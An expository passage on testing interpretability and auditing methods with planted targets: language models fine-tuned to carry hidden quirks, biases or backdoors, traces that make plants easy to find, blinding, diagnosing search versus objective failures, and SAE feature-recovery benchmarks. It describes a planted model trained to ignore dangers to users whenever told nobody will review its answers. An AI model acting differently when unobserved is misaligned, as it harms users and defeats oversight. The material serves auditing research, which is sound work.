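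Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on plants made in several ways and not treating the result from any single model as meaningful. Their models are small and their quirks harmless, so the differences between methods may not be the same size in larger models or for behaviours such as deception. But someone auditing a suspect model rarely knows how a hidden behaviour would have got there, so she should include at least one integrated or distilled plant and report the recovery rate separately for each method. If a search finds nine of ten plants trained on conversations and one of ten distilled plants, the pooled rate is 50%, which is far from the rate for either method.

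### Traces that make a plant too easy

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, explain one way a plant can be too easy to find. They examined 33 planted models, most of which had learned their behaviour from data on a single topic. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the plant. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the planted model's and averaged the differences over all the texts.

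These averages revealed a great deal about the planted topic, though they should have revealed little if fine-tuning had affected only that topic. When the team converted the averages into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the topic, depending on the model. The team also steered the models with the averages. One model, trained on risky financial advice, then responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

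The team then gave the words and the steered text to a language-model agent, which had to work out the subject of each model's training. It could also send five prompts to the planted model and its original. The agent identified at least the general topic for 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example is about the same topic, so a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced each activation's component along the average difference with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models, so the trace had been helping there. It lowered the loss on general text in two of the three, as expected if the trace was harmful elsewhere. Ordinary chat training, which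 covers many topics, left little or no trace. A search that finds a plant through such traces may therefore miss the same behaviour in a model that learned it during broader training.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces. The team added up to 80,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 about a false fact. Adding 4,000 made a clear difference, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for identifying the general topic. In one model, adding 4,000 reduced the traces to the original model's level, but the model also learned the false fact less firmly. The team recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what was planted.

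Later results are less encouraging. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two cases, easier in two, and about the same in four. Their results may differ from Minder and colleagues' because they retuned the training to keep the quirk equally strong, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the planted documents fixed and let the strength change. A weaker plant is harder to read regardless of mixing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in two of Minder and colleagues' three models the traces shrank a lot while the planted fact weakened only a little. The two teams also used different amounts of data and partly different tools.

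Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six of their comparisons. After training with one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original. Their medical models had almost no activation traces before mixing, so mixing had little to remove.

It therefore makes sense to look for traces first and mix in other data only if traces appear. Averaging activation differences takes little compute and does not require knowing the planted behaviour. If averaging alone identifies a plant, finding the same plant with a more elaborate search of the activations is little evidence of that search's value.

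### Damage that makes a plant too hard

The opposite error can occur when fine-tuning harms the model. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, point out that training on a narrow set of examples leaves most of a model's behaviour unconstrained by the loss, so that behaviour can then change in odd ways. Wang and colleagues cite Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) for evidence that many released model organisms follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences than the original models.

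Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a good plant. The model should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce natural outputs, meaning that its writing and activations on unrelated prompts should resemble the original's. To score the writing, they ask a judge to guess which of the two models wrote a piece of reasoning. If the judge is right with probability d, the score is

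2(1 − d), up to a maximum of 1.

The score is 1 when the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0 when the judge is always right.

They applied these criteria to 80 public models from the Pando suite, which make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. The models kept about 86% of the original's score on a test of chat quality. Their average score for natural reasoning was only 0.47, so the judge could identify them roughly three times in four. The original training had rewarded a single word, "yes" or "no", and the models gave no explanation when a user asked for one. An auditor who relies on asking questions would do badly on such a plant, even if she would do well on an undamaged model with the same rule.

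Damage also seems to affect tools that read activations. Wang and colleagues reran the logit lens on 19 of the Lottery models and found that quirks tended to be easier to read in models that more closely resembled their originals. The score for quirk-related words correlated with general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58).

The relationship was less simple in the medical models. A variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). These correlations do not prove that damage changes how easy a plant is to find. They do rule out any simple correction for damage, because an experimenter who knows that her plant is damaged still cannot tell whether its recovery rate is too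 high or too low.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, because in their tests it preserved more of the original model's abilities. They also reduce the damage by *merging*, which averages the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted

At q = 1 this is the planted model, and at q = 0 it is the original. The method works because the behaviour and the damage fade at different rates. In one model with the age bias, 72% of answers were biased at q = 1, and the rate stayed at about that level down to q = 0.8. It fell below the team's threshold only at q = 0.6 and lower. As q decreased, medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the original model's, and the score for natural reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1.

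These scores are proxies for realism, and Wang and colleagues warn that someone could optimise a plant for them without making it more realistic. A merged model might score well on all of them and still have an unmeasured artefact.

A plant that is too easy to find leads the experimenter to claim that a target is absent when the search might well have missed it. If the plant is too hard to find, she will discard a sound null result or extend a search that was already good enough. The first error is more dangerous for a claim of absence, so if she cannot make the plant realistic, she should make it harder to find than a real target.

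### Matching the strength

Kane and colleagues' 50% requirement suits a test that needs clear examples, but it is a poor general standard. The Lottery models that favour Italian food would all fail it. One of them showed its preference on 11.5% of prompts, compared with 3.0% for its original model. With 435 prompts each, the 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 12 percentage points, so the planted preference is clearly present. For an auditor worried about a behaviour that appears in one conversation out of ten, this model is a better test target than one that mentions submarines three-quarters of the time.

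Often she does not know how strong the real target would be, so she can plant the same behaviour at several strengths, such as 10%, 30% and 80%, and find where the search begins to fail. Merging is a convenient way to do this, because changing q requires no new training. She has to measure the behaviour at every value of q, since q = 0.5 will not generally give half the original rate. Szablewski and colleagues did not vary the strength of any one quirk, so their results do not show how quickly recovery declines as a behaviour becomes rarer.

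A planted target's difficulty depends on more than its strength. For a backdoor, the length of the trigger and the number of poisoned training examples may matter just as much. For a feature, difficulty may depend on how many examples contain it, as in the toy networks that needed about ten exposures to each feature.

### Controls and the recovery criterion

An unplanted control should go through the same training as the plant, apart from the target itself. In another experiment, Kane and colleagues trained a model to ignore obvious dangers in a user's plans whenever the instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, and to warn the user otherwise. They trained the control to give the warning whatever the instructions were. If they had used the original model as the control, a search could have told the two apart just by detecting that one had been fine-tuned.

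Models with a different planted target can also serve as controls. Szablewski and colleagues estimated a *noise floor* by applying the judge for each quirk to models with a different quirk. This revealed false alarms that would have been hard to predict. For the activation oracle, nearly all of them came from a single prompt about a future ruled by intelligent machines. With sparse autoencoders, 7.0% of the top features in the highest-scoring Italian-food model seemed relevant to the quirk. This was below the noise floor of 7.5%, but without that comparison it might have looked like a weak detection.

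A few controls cannot establish a low false-alarm rate. If a search raises no false alarms on 20 controls, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is still 13.9%, calculated with the same formula as for failed restarts.

The recovery criterion can change the result more than any improvement to the search. Minder and colleagues graded their agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required the general topic, and higher grades required specific details. The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the models but at least 4 on only 30%. Only the second figure is relevant to an auditor who needs to know exactly what a model will do. She should apply the same criterion to the main search as to the planted one. If she counts a vague hint as success on the planted targets, she must follow up every equally vague hint in the suspect model before reporting a null result.

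The criterion also has to specify in advance which outputs count. In their main comparisons, Szablewski and colleagues report each model's score at its best layer, which they could identify because they knew the quirk. An auditor who doesn't know the quirk must either choose one layer beforehand or examine several and accept the extra false alarms, and she should calculate the recovery rate under the same rule.

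### Hiding the answer

Someone who knows the answer will find it more easily, because they may recognise a relevant word in a list of a hundred or stop adjusting the settings once the right phrase appears. Szablewski and colleagues guarded against this for two of their tools, the oracle and steering. One language model, which had not been told the quirk, read the tool's output and proposed an explanation, and a second model, which had been told, graded the proposal. They also kept the quirk's subject out of the prompts used with these tools. For the logit lens, the judge had been told the quirk and picked out the relevant words directly. Those scores show that the output contained the relevant information, but not that an auditor who didn't know the quirk would have noticed it.

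In a small team, one person can build the plants and controls, give all the models neutral names, and keep the key. That person should also hide file dates, model sizes and training logs, which can give the plants away. A second person runs the search on every model, including the suspect one if possible, and writes down an answer for each. Since the second person does not know how many models contain a plant, "nothing found" is always a possible answer. The first person reveals the key only after the answers are final.

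A search can overfit to its plants even with blinding if the same plants guide the tuning. Suppose a search has a 40% chance of recovering each plant at any setting, and the experimenter tries 20 settings on the same ten plants. If chance affects each setting independently, the best setting will recover about seven of the ten on average. On ten new plants, it would recover only about four, because the extra three came from picking the luckiest setting.

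The remedy is to divide the plants into a practice set for tuning the search and a test set for measuring its recovery rate. The two sets should differ in more than their random seeds. If all the plants come from conversations in the same style, tuning can produce a search that detects the style and does well on the test without finding any behaviours. Reserving one training method, base model or type of behaviour for the test set makes the test much harder.

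Planted targets also stop being a fair test once the experimenter has used them to tune the search. If she changes the search because it did badly, she needs new plants for the next measurement. The same applies to public collections such as AuditBench. Once researchers have developed several generations of tools on the same models, even someone who has never looked at the collection may be using a search designed around it.

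## Starting from the known answer to see whether the search or the objective failed

When a search misses a planted target, the experimenter can do something that is impossible with an unknown one: put the answer into the loss function and see how it scores. She needs three numbers:

1. the loss at the planted answer
2. the loss where the optimiser ends up if it starts at the planted answer
3. the best loss from random starts

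In a trigger search, the researcher would score the planted phrase and then run the search's usual token swaps on it. This takes about as much compute as one more run.

Suppose the best of 50 random starts reached a loss of 0.42, and the search is then run again starting from the planted trigger. If the trigger has a loss of 0.30 and the search leaves it unchanged, the search failed, because the random starts missed a better solution. If the trigger has a loss of 0.55 and the search swaps its tokens until the loss falls to 0.42, the objective failed, because it assigns a lower loss to other tokens than to the trigger.

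| Loss at the answer, compared with random starts | Run started at the answer | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Stays | Search failure | More or longer runs, other starting points, another optimiser |
| Higher | Leaves for a lower loss | Objective failure | Change the loss or the data |
| Higher | Stays | Objective failure, with the answer at a local minimum | Change the loss or the data |
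| Lower | Leaves for a still lower loss | Both failures | Repair the objective, then repeat the test |
| Equal, but random starts end at other solutions | Stays, or drifts with no change in loss | The data do not identify the target | Collect data that separate the solutions, or claim less |

Even if a run started from the known answer stays there, the objective may still be at fault, because the answer may be only a local minimum and a wrong solution elsewhere may have a lower loss. The experimenter therefore also has to compare the loss at the known answer with the loss at the solution the original search found.

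Noise can make a good answer look unstable. In the earlier quadratic example with a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts exactly at the minimum climbs to an average loss of 0.111. Because the loss rose, this is not an objective failure. Lowering the learning rate before reading the result removes most of the effect. On training data, an optimiser can nearly always get slightly below the loss of the true answer by fitting noise, which can be mistaken for an objective failure. All three losses should therefore be measured on the same set of fresh examples.

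After a search failure, it helps to know how close to the answer a run must start in order to find it. The experimenter can replace one token of a ten-token trigger, then two, then three, start a search from each altered trigger, and see when the search stops restoring the original. These runs don't count towards the recovery rate because they start with part of the answer.

### An objective that favours the wrong features

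A small example with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows how a wrong answer can score better on an objective than the right one. The SAE's loss is the squared error in rebuilding each activation from the learned directions, plus λ times an L1 penalty, which sums how strongly the SAE uses each direction.

Let the true features v₁ and v₂ be orthogonal unit vectors. Each has strength 1 when active, and v₂ is never active without v₁. For example, v₁ might stand for "starts with S" and v₂ for the word "short". The only non-zero inputs are then v₁ and v₁ + v₂.

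With the true pair of directions, the second input is 1·v₁ + 1·v₂, which costs 2 in L1 penalty. Now replace v₂ with the merged direction

m = (v₁ + v₂)/√2,

which also has length 1. The same input is now √2·m, which costs √2, or about 1.41. The input v₁ costs 1 in both cases, and both pairs reconstruct everything perfectly. If v₁ occurs alone in 20% of examples and with v₂ in 5%, the average penalty is 0.300 for the true pair and 0.271 for the merged one.

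No other set of unit-length directions can reconstruct these inputs perfectly with a lower penalty. A weighted sum of such directions is never longer than the total of their strengths, and v₁ + v₂ has length √2, so its penalty must be at least √2.

The truth is not even a local minimum. Tilt the second direction by an angle θ from v₂ towards v₁. Reconstruction stays perfect for any θ up to 45°, and the penalty on v₁ + v₂ becomes

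1 − tan θ + 1/cos θ.

The penalty is 2 at 0°, 1.84 at 10°, 1.70 at 20° and 1.41 at 45°. It falls as soon as the direction tilts, so an optimiser that starts at the true features will leave them, and more steps will take it further away.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a version of this without the limit on length. The merged direction can then have length √2 and a strength of 1, so the penalty on the combined input falls from 2 to 1. They also trained a small SAE on four artificial features, which recovered all four when the features occurred independently but merged two of them when one occurred only with the other.

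The same effect occurs without an L1 penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs that fix L0, the average number of directions used per input. In one experiment, the data had five features, with two active on average, and one feature tended to occur with the other four. They started an SAE at the true features but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from the true features, and the directions for those four features each took on part of the fifth. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the true features.

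In a larger experiment with 50 features, an average of 11 were active. With an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73 and the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing the one with the lower loss would have meant rejecting the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the truth is not a local minimum when L0 is too low. Suppose features i and j are both active with strength 1, but the limit leaves room only for direction i. The SAE then misses feature j completely, for a squared error of 1. Adding a small amount ε of direction j to direction i, and rescaling it to length 1, changes the error to

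(1 − ε)² / (1 + ε²),

which is about 0.80 for ε = 0.1. On inputs that the SAE used to reconstruct perfectly, the change adds an error of only about 0.01 or 0.02, because the harm grows with ε² while the benefit grows with ε. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average loss if inputs of the first kind occur at all. The proof assumes that the encoder and decoder share their weights and have no bias terms. In the trained SAEs, which did not have these restrictions, uncorrelated features did not mix.

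### Repairing the objective

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repaired the objective by setting L0 to the true value of 11, and the SAE then learned all 50 features. But correcting the value partway through a run did not always work. When they started with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11 over 25,000 steps, many features were still wrong after another 5,000 steps. The SAE did learn the correct features when they started at 20 and lowered L0 to 11. A solution learned under a bad objective can evidently become a local minimum of the corrected one, so the experimenter should start new runs after a repair instead of continuing old ones.

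In the merged-feature example, adding inputs where v₂ occurs alone would help. A direction tilted by θ reconstructs such an input with a squared error of at least sin²θ, which is 0.5 for the fully merged direction. If v₂ occurs alone as often as it occurs with v₁, and λ is 0.1, the best tilt falls from 45° to about 3°. The true solution is still not exactly at the minimum, but it is close enough for most recovery criteria. Similarly, when Chanin and colleagues let the dependent feature occur alone 5% of the time, the merging in a trained SAE weakened but did not disappear.

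### When several answers tie

If we remove the penalty by setting λ to zero and keep only the original inputs, v₁ and v₁ + v₂, every tilt from 0° to 45° gives a loss of zero. A run that starts at the truth will stay there, while runs from random starts will end at different tilts with the same loss. The runs disagree because the data cannot distinguish v₂ from a mixture of v₁ and v₂, not because the search or the objective failed.

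Statisticians call such a target non-identifiable. The problem is common in biology, where several mechanisms can explain the same measurements. In *Efficient inference and identifiability analysis for differential equation models with random parameters*, Browning, Drovandi and colleagues (2022) study tumours grown in the laboratory, whose sizes might vary because of differences in initial size, growth or measurement. One of their tools is the profile likelihood. The experimenter fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the highest likelihood against the fixed value. If the curve is flat, the data do not determine that parameter. In the example, the profile for the tilt is flat from 0° to 45°.

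The experimenter can also compute a profile in the main search, because it does not require knowing the answer. If the profile is flat there, the best remedy is data that separate the tied solutions. Inputs with v₂ alone would rule out tilts towards v₁, and a small penalty would rule out tilts away from v₁. If she cannot get such data, she should report the whole set of tied solutions. If only the planted solution counted as a recovery, the other tied solutions would count as misses and the search would look worse than it is.

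### Planted solutions in combinatorial problems

In some problems, the experimenter can plant an answer that no other solution can beat. Graph colouring, for example, means giving each vertex of a network one of q colours so that no link joins two vertices of the same colour. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, plant a solution by colouring the vertices at random and then adding random links only between vertices of different colours. If the loss is the number of links that join matching colours, the planted colouring has a loss of zero. This rules out an objective failure, but not a search failure or a tie.

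To study the search, they used belief propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly updates the probability of each colour at every vertex from the probabilities at neighbouring vertices. They started it both at random and at the planted colouring. The results depended on the average number of links per vertex:

| Links per vertex | Started at the planted colouring | Started at random | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
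| Few | Drifts to equal probabilities for all colours | Equal probabilities | Almost all valid colourings form one large group |
| More | Stays near the planted colouring | Equal probabilities | The planted group is one of exponentially many similar groups |
| More still | Stays near the planted colouring | Equal probabilities | The planted group contains most of the valid colourings, but the search does not reach it |
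| Above (q − 1)² | Stays near the planted colouring | Finds the planted colouring | The random start is unstable and leads to the answer |

With five colours, the last threshold is 16. Someone who only runs the algorithm can't tell the two middle rows apart, although the first is a tie and the second is a search failure. Krzakala and Zdeborová could because they had also calculated how many valid colourings each group contains.

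In the upper part of the third range, a purely random network would have no valid colouring, so the only valid colourings are those in the planted group. Several leading algorithms still could not find a solution there in a reasonable time. Local search fails because the barriers between groups of solutions grow with the size of the network.

A search failure is easier to repair above 16 links per vertex. At 20, Krzakala and Zdeborová used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often. Fast annealing got stuck, but sufficiently slow annealing found the planted colouring. Longer runs are therefore a good remedy only above that threshold.

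A search from a random start can also stop at a less accurate version of the answer. *Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems* (Ricci-Tersenghi, Semerjian and Zdeborová, 2018) describes a "hybrid-hard" range in which efficient algorithms do better than guessing but do not reach the best possible accuracy. If a run that starts at the known answer stays much more accurate than the runs from random starts, their weak results may be due to the search rather than a weak signal in the data.

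Small changes to the planted target can determine whether a hard range exists. Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues found no hard range in networks with two hidden communities of equal size, but found one when the smaller community contained less than about 21% of the vertices. An experimenter who tested a method only on equal communities could easily overestimate how well it would find a small one.

### Planting without leaving clues

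A planted solution can be easier to find than a natural one because the planting method leaves clues. This happens in satisfiability problems, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause such as "A or not B or C" holds if at least one of its three parts is true.

The obvious way to plant a solution is to choose an assignment at random, generate random clauses, and discard any that the assignment violates. Three given variables can form eight clauses, depending on which are negated, and the planted assignment violates only the one whose literals are all false. In the other seven, 12 of the 21 literals (57%) are true. Each variable therefore tends to appear in the form, negated or not, that is true under the planted assignment. For a variable that appears in 100 clauses, choosing the more common form gives the right value about 92% of the time.

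*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) identifies this bias as the reason such instances are easy, and describes distributions that make true and false parts equally common. One way to do this with three-part clauses is to also discard those whose parts are all true. Exactly half of the remaining parts are then true, so counting single variables reveals nothing. However, two parts of the same clause now have opposite truth values two-thirds of the time, so an algorithm could still get information from pairs. The paper ranks planting methods by how large a group of variables an algorithm must examine before it finds any information about the solution.

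Researchers call a plant *quiet* when it barely changes the statistical properties of the instance. Colouring suits quiet planting because, by symmetry, every colour is equally likely at every vertex of a random network, and planting does not change that. Krzakala and Zdeborová found that one search algorithm made the same progress on planted and purely random networks. *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) proves, for a broad class of problems, that planting stays quiet exactly up to the point where a few large groups begin to dominate the solutions. This point is the boundary between the second and third rows of the table above.

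The simple method is not quiet for random satisfiability problems, because a variable that appears more often without negation is more likely to be true. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012) avoids this by giving some solutions more weight than others. Other methods control the number of solutions. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) uses problems whose solutions are isolated and far apart, and describes instances with only one solution, which avoids ties. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) gives the first way to hide several solutions quietly at chosen distances from each other. Such instances could test whether a search that finds one solution also finds the others.

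A quiet plant can still be easy for the right algorithm. One example comes from spin glasses, physical models in which each of many spins is +1 or −1 and random couplings between them impose conflicting preferences. To plant a solution, choose the spins s at random, pick random groups of three, and set each coupling to

J = sᵢ sⱼ sₖ.

The planted spins satisfy every coupling, but neither statistics on single spins or pairs nor belief propagation from a random start reveals anything about them. However, each coupling fixes only whether the number of −1 spins in its group is odd or even, so it is a linear equation. Krzakala and Zdeborová point out that solving these equations finds the answer quickly. An experimenter who uses a quiet plant should therefore check that it is hard to find with the kind of search she is testing, and not only with simple statistics.

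### Checking small cases exhaustively

If a problem is small enough, the experimenter can find the true optimum by trying every solution, without planting one. Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tree-of-Evidence* for a method that explains medical predictions. The method searches for a few pieces of evidence, such as an hour of vital signs or a passage from a radiology report, that are enough to reproduce a model's prediction. It uses beam search, adding one piece at a time and keeping the eight best sets at each step.

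For sets of one and three pieces, beam search and full enumeration differed by less than 0.001 in AUROC, a measure of how well the predictions rank patients by risk. On a separate task, detecting software faults, beam search was 0.0071 worse.

The check is weaker than it looks from these numbers. With one piece, beam search tries every candidate, so it could hardly have failed. With three, it scores at most 336 of the 13,244 possible sets, or about 2.5%. The main results use five pieces, where beam search scores at most about 0.03% of more than a million possible sets and full enumeration was not feasible. Beam search also had a slightly higher AUROC than enumeration on the medical data, which would be impossible if both were maximising AUROC. The search instead maximises a score that rewards confidence and closeness to the original prediction and penalises extra evidence. Comparing that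 score directly would have been a better test of the search.

A machine translation model assigns a probability to every possible output, and beam search looks for the most probable one. Researchers in this field call search failures *search errors* and objective failures *model errors*, according to *Neural Machine Translation* (2019).

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search and ran it on a full English–German test set. Beam search missed the best-scoring output for most sentences, even when it kept 100 candidates at each step. But for more than half of the sentences, the best-scoring output was an empty translation. The objective had also failed, but the search failures had hidden this. A perfect search would have made the translations much worse.

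There was already some evidence of this in translation quality. *Neural Machine Translation* describes a model whose translation quality peaked with a beam of 10, then fell with larger beams as the outputs became too short. The same warning sign appears in a budget ladder when the loss improves but the target quantity does not.

The failures also depend on the task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) studied models that produce single inflected words and found that the empty string was the best-scoring output only in extreme cases, such as models trained on fewer than 100 examples. Checking beam search and its objective only on single words would therefore have missed the problem with sentences.

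An objective can fail on a large search even if it works on a small one, because more candidates mean more chances for a wrong one to score well by luck. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) shows that when models predict the results of expensive experiments, the expected overestimate for the top-ranked candidate can grow with √(ln N), where N is the number of candidates.

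Suppose the target's score is 3.5 points above the average wrong candidate's, and the wrong candidates' scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 wrong candidates will be about 2.5 points above average, so the target will usually rank first. The best of a million will be about 4.9 points above average, so at least one will almost certainly outscore the target. An exhaustive check on 100 candidates would therefore miss the objective's failure on the larger set.

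To check whether results on small problems carry over to the full-size one, the experimenter can enumerate every candidate answer for problems of several sizes and plot how often the target ranks first and how often the search finds the true optimum. If either rate falls as the problems grow, the small problems are a poor guide to the full-size one. At full size, where enumeration is no longer possible, she can still plant an answer and compare its loss with the lowest loss the search finds.

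## Recovering planted features with sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so we can't tell how many of them a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has missed. Researchers instead train SAEs on artificial activations built from hundreds or thousands of directions they chose themselves, then count how many of these planted features the SAE recovers. Results range from nearly all of them to none.

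### Building the activations

Most of these studies follow the same recipe. The experimenter draws m random directions f₁, …, f_m of length 1 in a space with n dimensions, where m is larger than n. For every example, she picks a few features at random to be active, gives each one a strength, and adds them up:

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b_m c_m f_m

Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. The SAE receives only x and must learn the directions from it. Because there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and each overlaps slightly with many others. Many researchers think language models represent features this way, which they call superposition.

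In an early version of the test, described in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), the AI company Conjecture planted twice as many features as dimensions. An SAE with a plain L1 penalty recovered almost all of them. The result held when the strength of the penalty varied by almost a factor of ten, and when the SAE had up to eight times as many directions as there were features. But when the penalty was too weak, the SAE could reconstruct its inputs well while recovering the features poorly.

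### Scoring recovery

The basic measure is the cosine similarity between a planted feature f and a learned direction d:

cos(f, d) = f·d / (‖f‖ ‖d‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest score for a feature is its best cosine, the highest value over all the learned directions:

best cosine of fᵢ = max over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The best cosine can overstate how well an SAE has recovered the planted features, because one learned direction can be the best match for several of them. Suppose the planted features v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal, and the SAE has learned the merged direction (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and a second direction orthogonal to v₁ and v₂. Each feature then has a best cosine of 0.71, although the SAE has found neither.

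One-to-one matching prevents this by letting each learned direction count for only one feature. An algorithm picks the pairs that give the highest total similarity. In the example, one feature gets 0.71 and the other gets 0, so the average falls to 0.35. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use this version for N features and L learned directions, all of length 1:

matching score = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |dⱼ·fᵢ| over the matched pairs

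The absolute value means that a learned direction exactly opposite to a feature counts as a perfect match. Because the score is divided by min(L, N), an SAE with only 4,096 directions could also get a perfect score on 16,384 features while missing three-quarters of them.

To count recovered features, the experimenter also needs a threshold for the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest learned direction. A cosine of 0.95 allows an angle of 18° between them, 0.8 allows 37°, and 0.7 allows 46°. She should also compare her results with chance. If 256 learned directions in 64 dimensions were random, a typical feature would still have a cosine of about 0.34 with the closest one.

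These scores measure where a learned direction points. Researchers often also want to know whether it becomes active at the right times. Precision is the share of a direction's activations that occur when the feature is really present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the direction catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

None of these scores is available for a real language model, where the features are unknown. Researchers there usually report how well the SAE's output x̂ reproduces its input, as the explained variance:

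explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average input.

### TopK finds what three other methods miss

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the test harder by planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active in each example. They gave every SAE 3,200 directions and set it to use 20 of them per input, so both settings matched the truth. They compared four kinds of SAE:

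- TopK keeps the k strongest directions for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more directions than others.
- JumpReLU ignores a direction unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups of directions, so that the first group has to reconstruct the input alone, then the first two together, and so on.

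In one experiment, every feature was active in 0.625% of examples. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about one example in 16 to one in 316,000, because features in real models also seem to differ greatly in frequency.

| SAE | Equal frequencies | Uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK | 3 features of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
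| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful methods explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would accept as fairly good. BatchTopK's count of three features uses a lenient threshold of 0.8.

The TopK SAE found the planted features using the same data, number of directions and scoring as the other three SAEs. This rules out the possibility that the other three failed because the scoring was broken or because 3,200 features in 100 dimensions overlap too much for any method to separate them. Their failures must come from their objectives or from the way training searched for a solution.

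An experimenter could find out which explanation is right by starting a BatchTopK SAE at the directions the TopK SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but that is compatible with either explanation.

The feature frequencies explain much of the second column. Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Under the distribution they used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK missed more than half of the features, but those were hardly ever active, so finding them would have improved its reconstruction very little. All four methods had an explained variance of about 0.71, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others.

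An overall recovery rate is misleading in such a case. An auditor who wants to know whether an SAE would reveal a rare feature needs the recovery rate for planted features that are equally rare. She should also check how often those features appeared in the training data. The toy networks in Henighan and colleagues' study needed roughly ten appearances of a feature, which would take about three million examples for a feature active once in 316,000.

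### When TopK fails too

TopK's success does not carry over to every planted dictionary (the full set of planted directions). Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. They trained on a million examples for five epochs, with three seeds, and measured the average cosine under one-to-one matching. With equal frequencies, the results were:

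| Planted features | SAE with an L1 penalty | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Random directions would score about 0.14 in the last row, so TopK had learned almost nothing about the largest dictionary. Yet this dictionary has only 16 features per dimension, half as many as the one TopK recovered in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments also differ in dimension, number of active features and training, so the number of features per dimension is evidently a poor guide to difficulty.

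Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, recovered the planted features almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and frequency pattern. ConSDL replaces the encoder of a normal SAE, which computes activations in a single pass, with a short optimisation for each input. This optimisation finds the few activations that best reconstruct the input from the current directions. ConSDL then updates the directions and repeats the process. It also penalises directions that are active together and point almost the same way, which stops it from learning duplicates.

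Choi and colleagues kept the directions from trained SAEs and recomputed only the strengths to see how much of the problem lay in the encoder. For an SAE with an L1 penalty and 3,072 features, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE with 12,288 features, it stayed at 0.02 because training had produced the wrong directions, which a better encoder cannot correct.

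### More realistic features

Treating features as independent is a simplification. In a language model, a feature for golden retrievers would probably be active only when the feature for dogs is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built such relationships into SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Other features tend to occur together, and some features are active more often than others.

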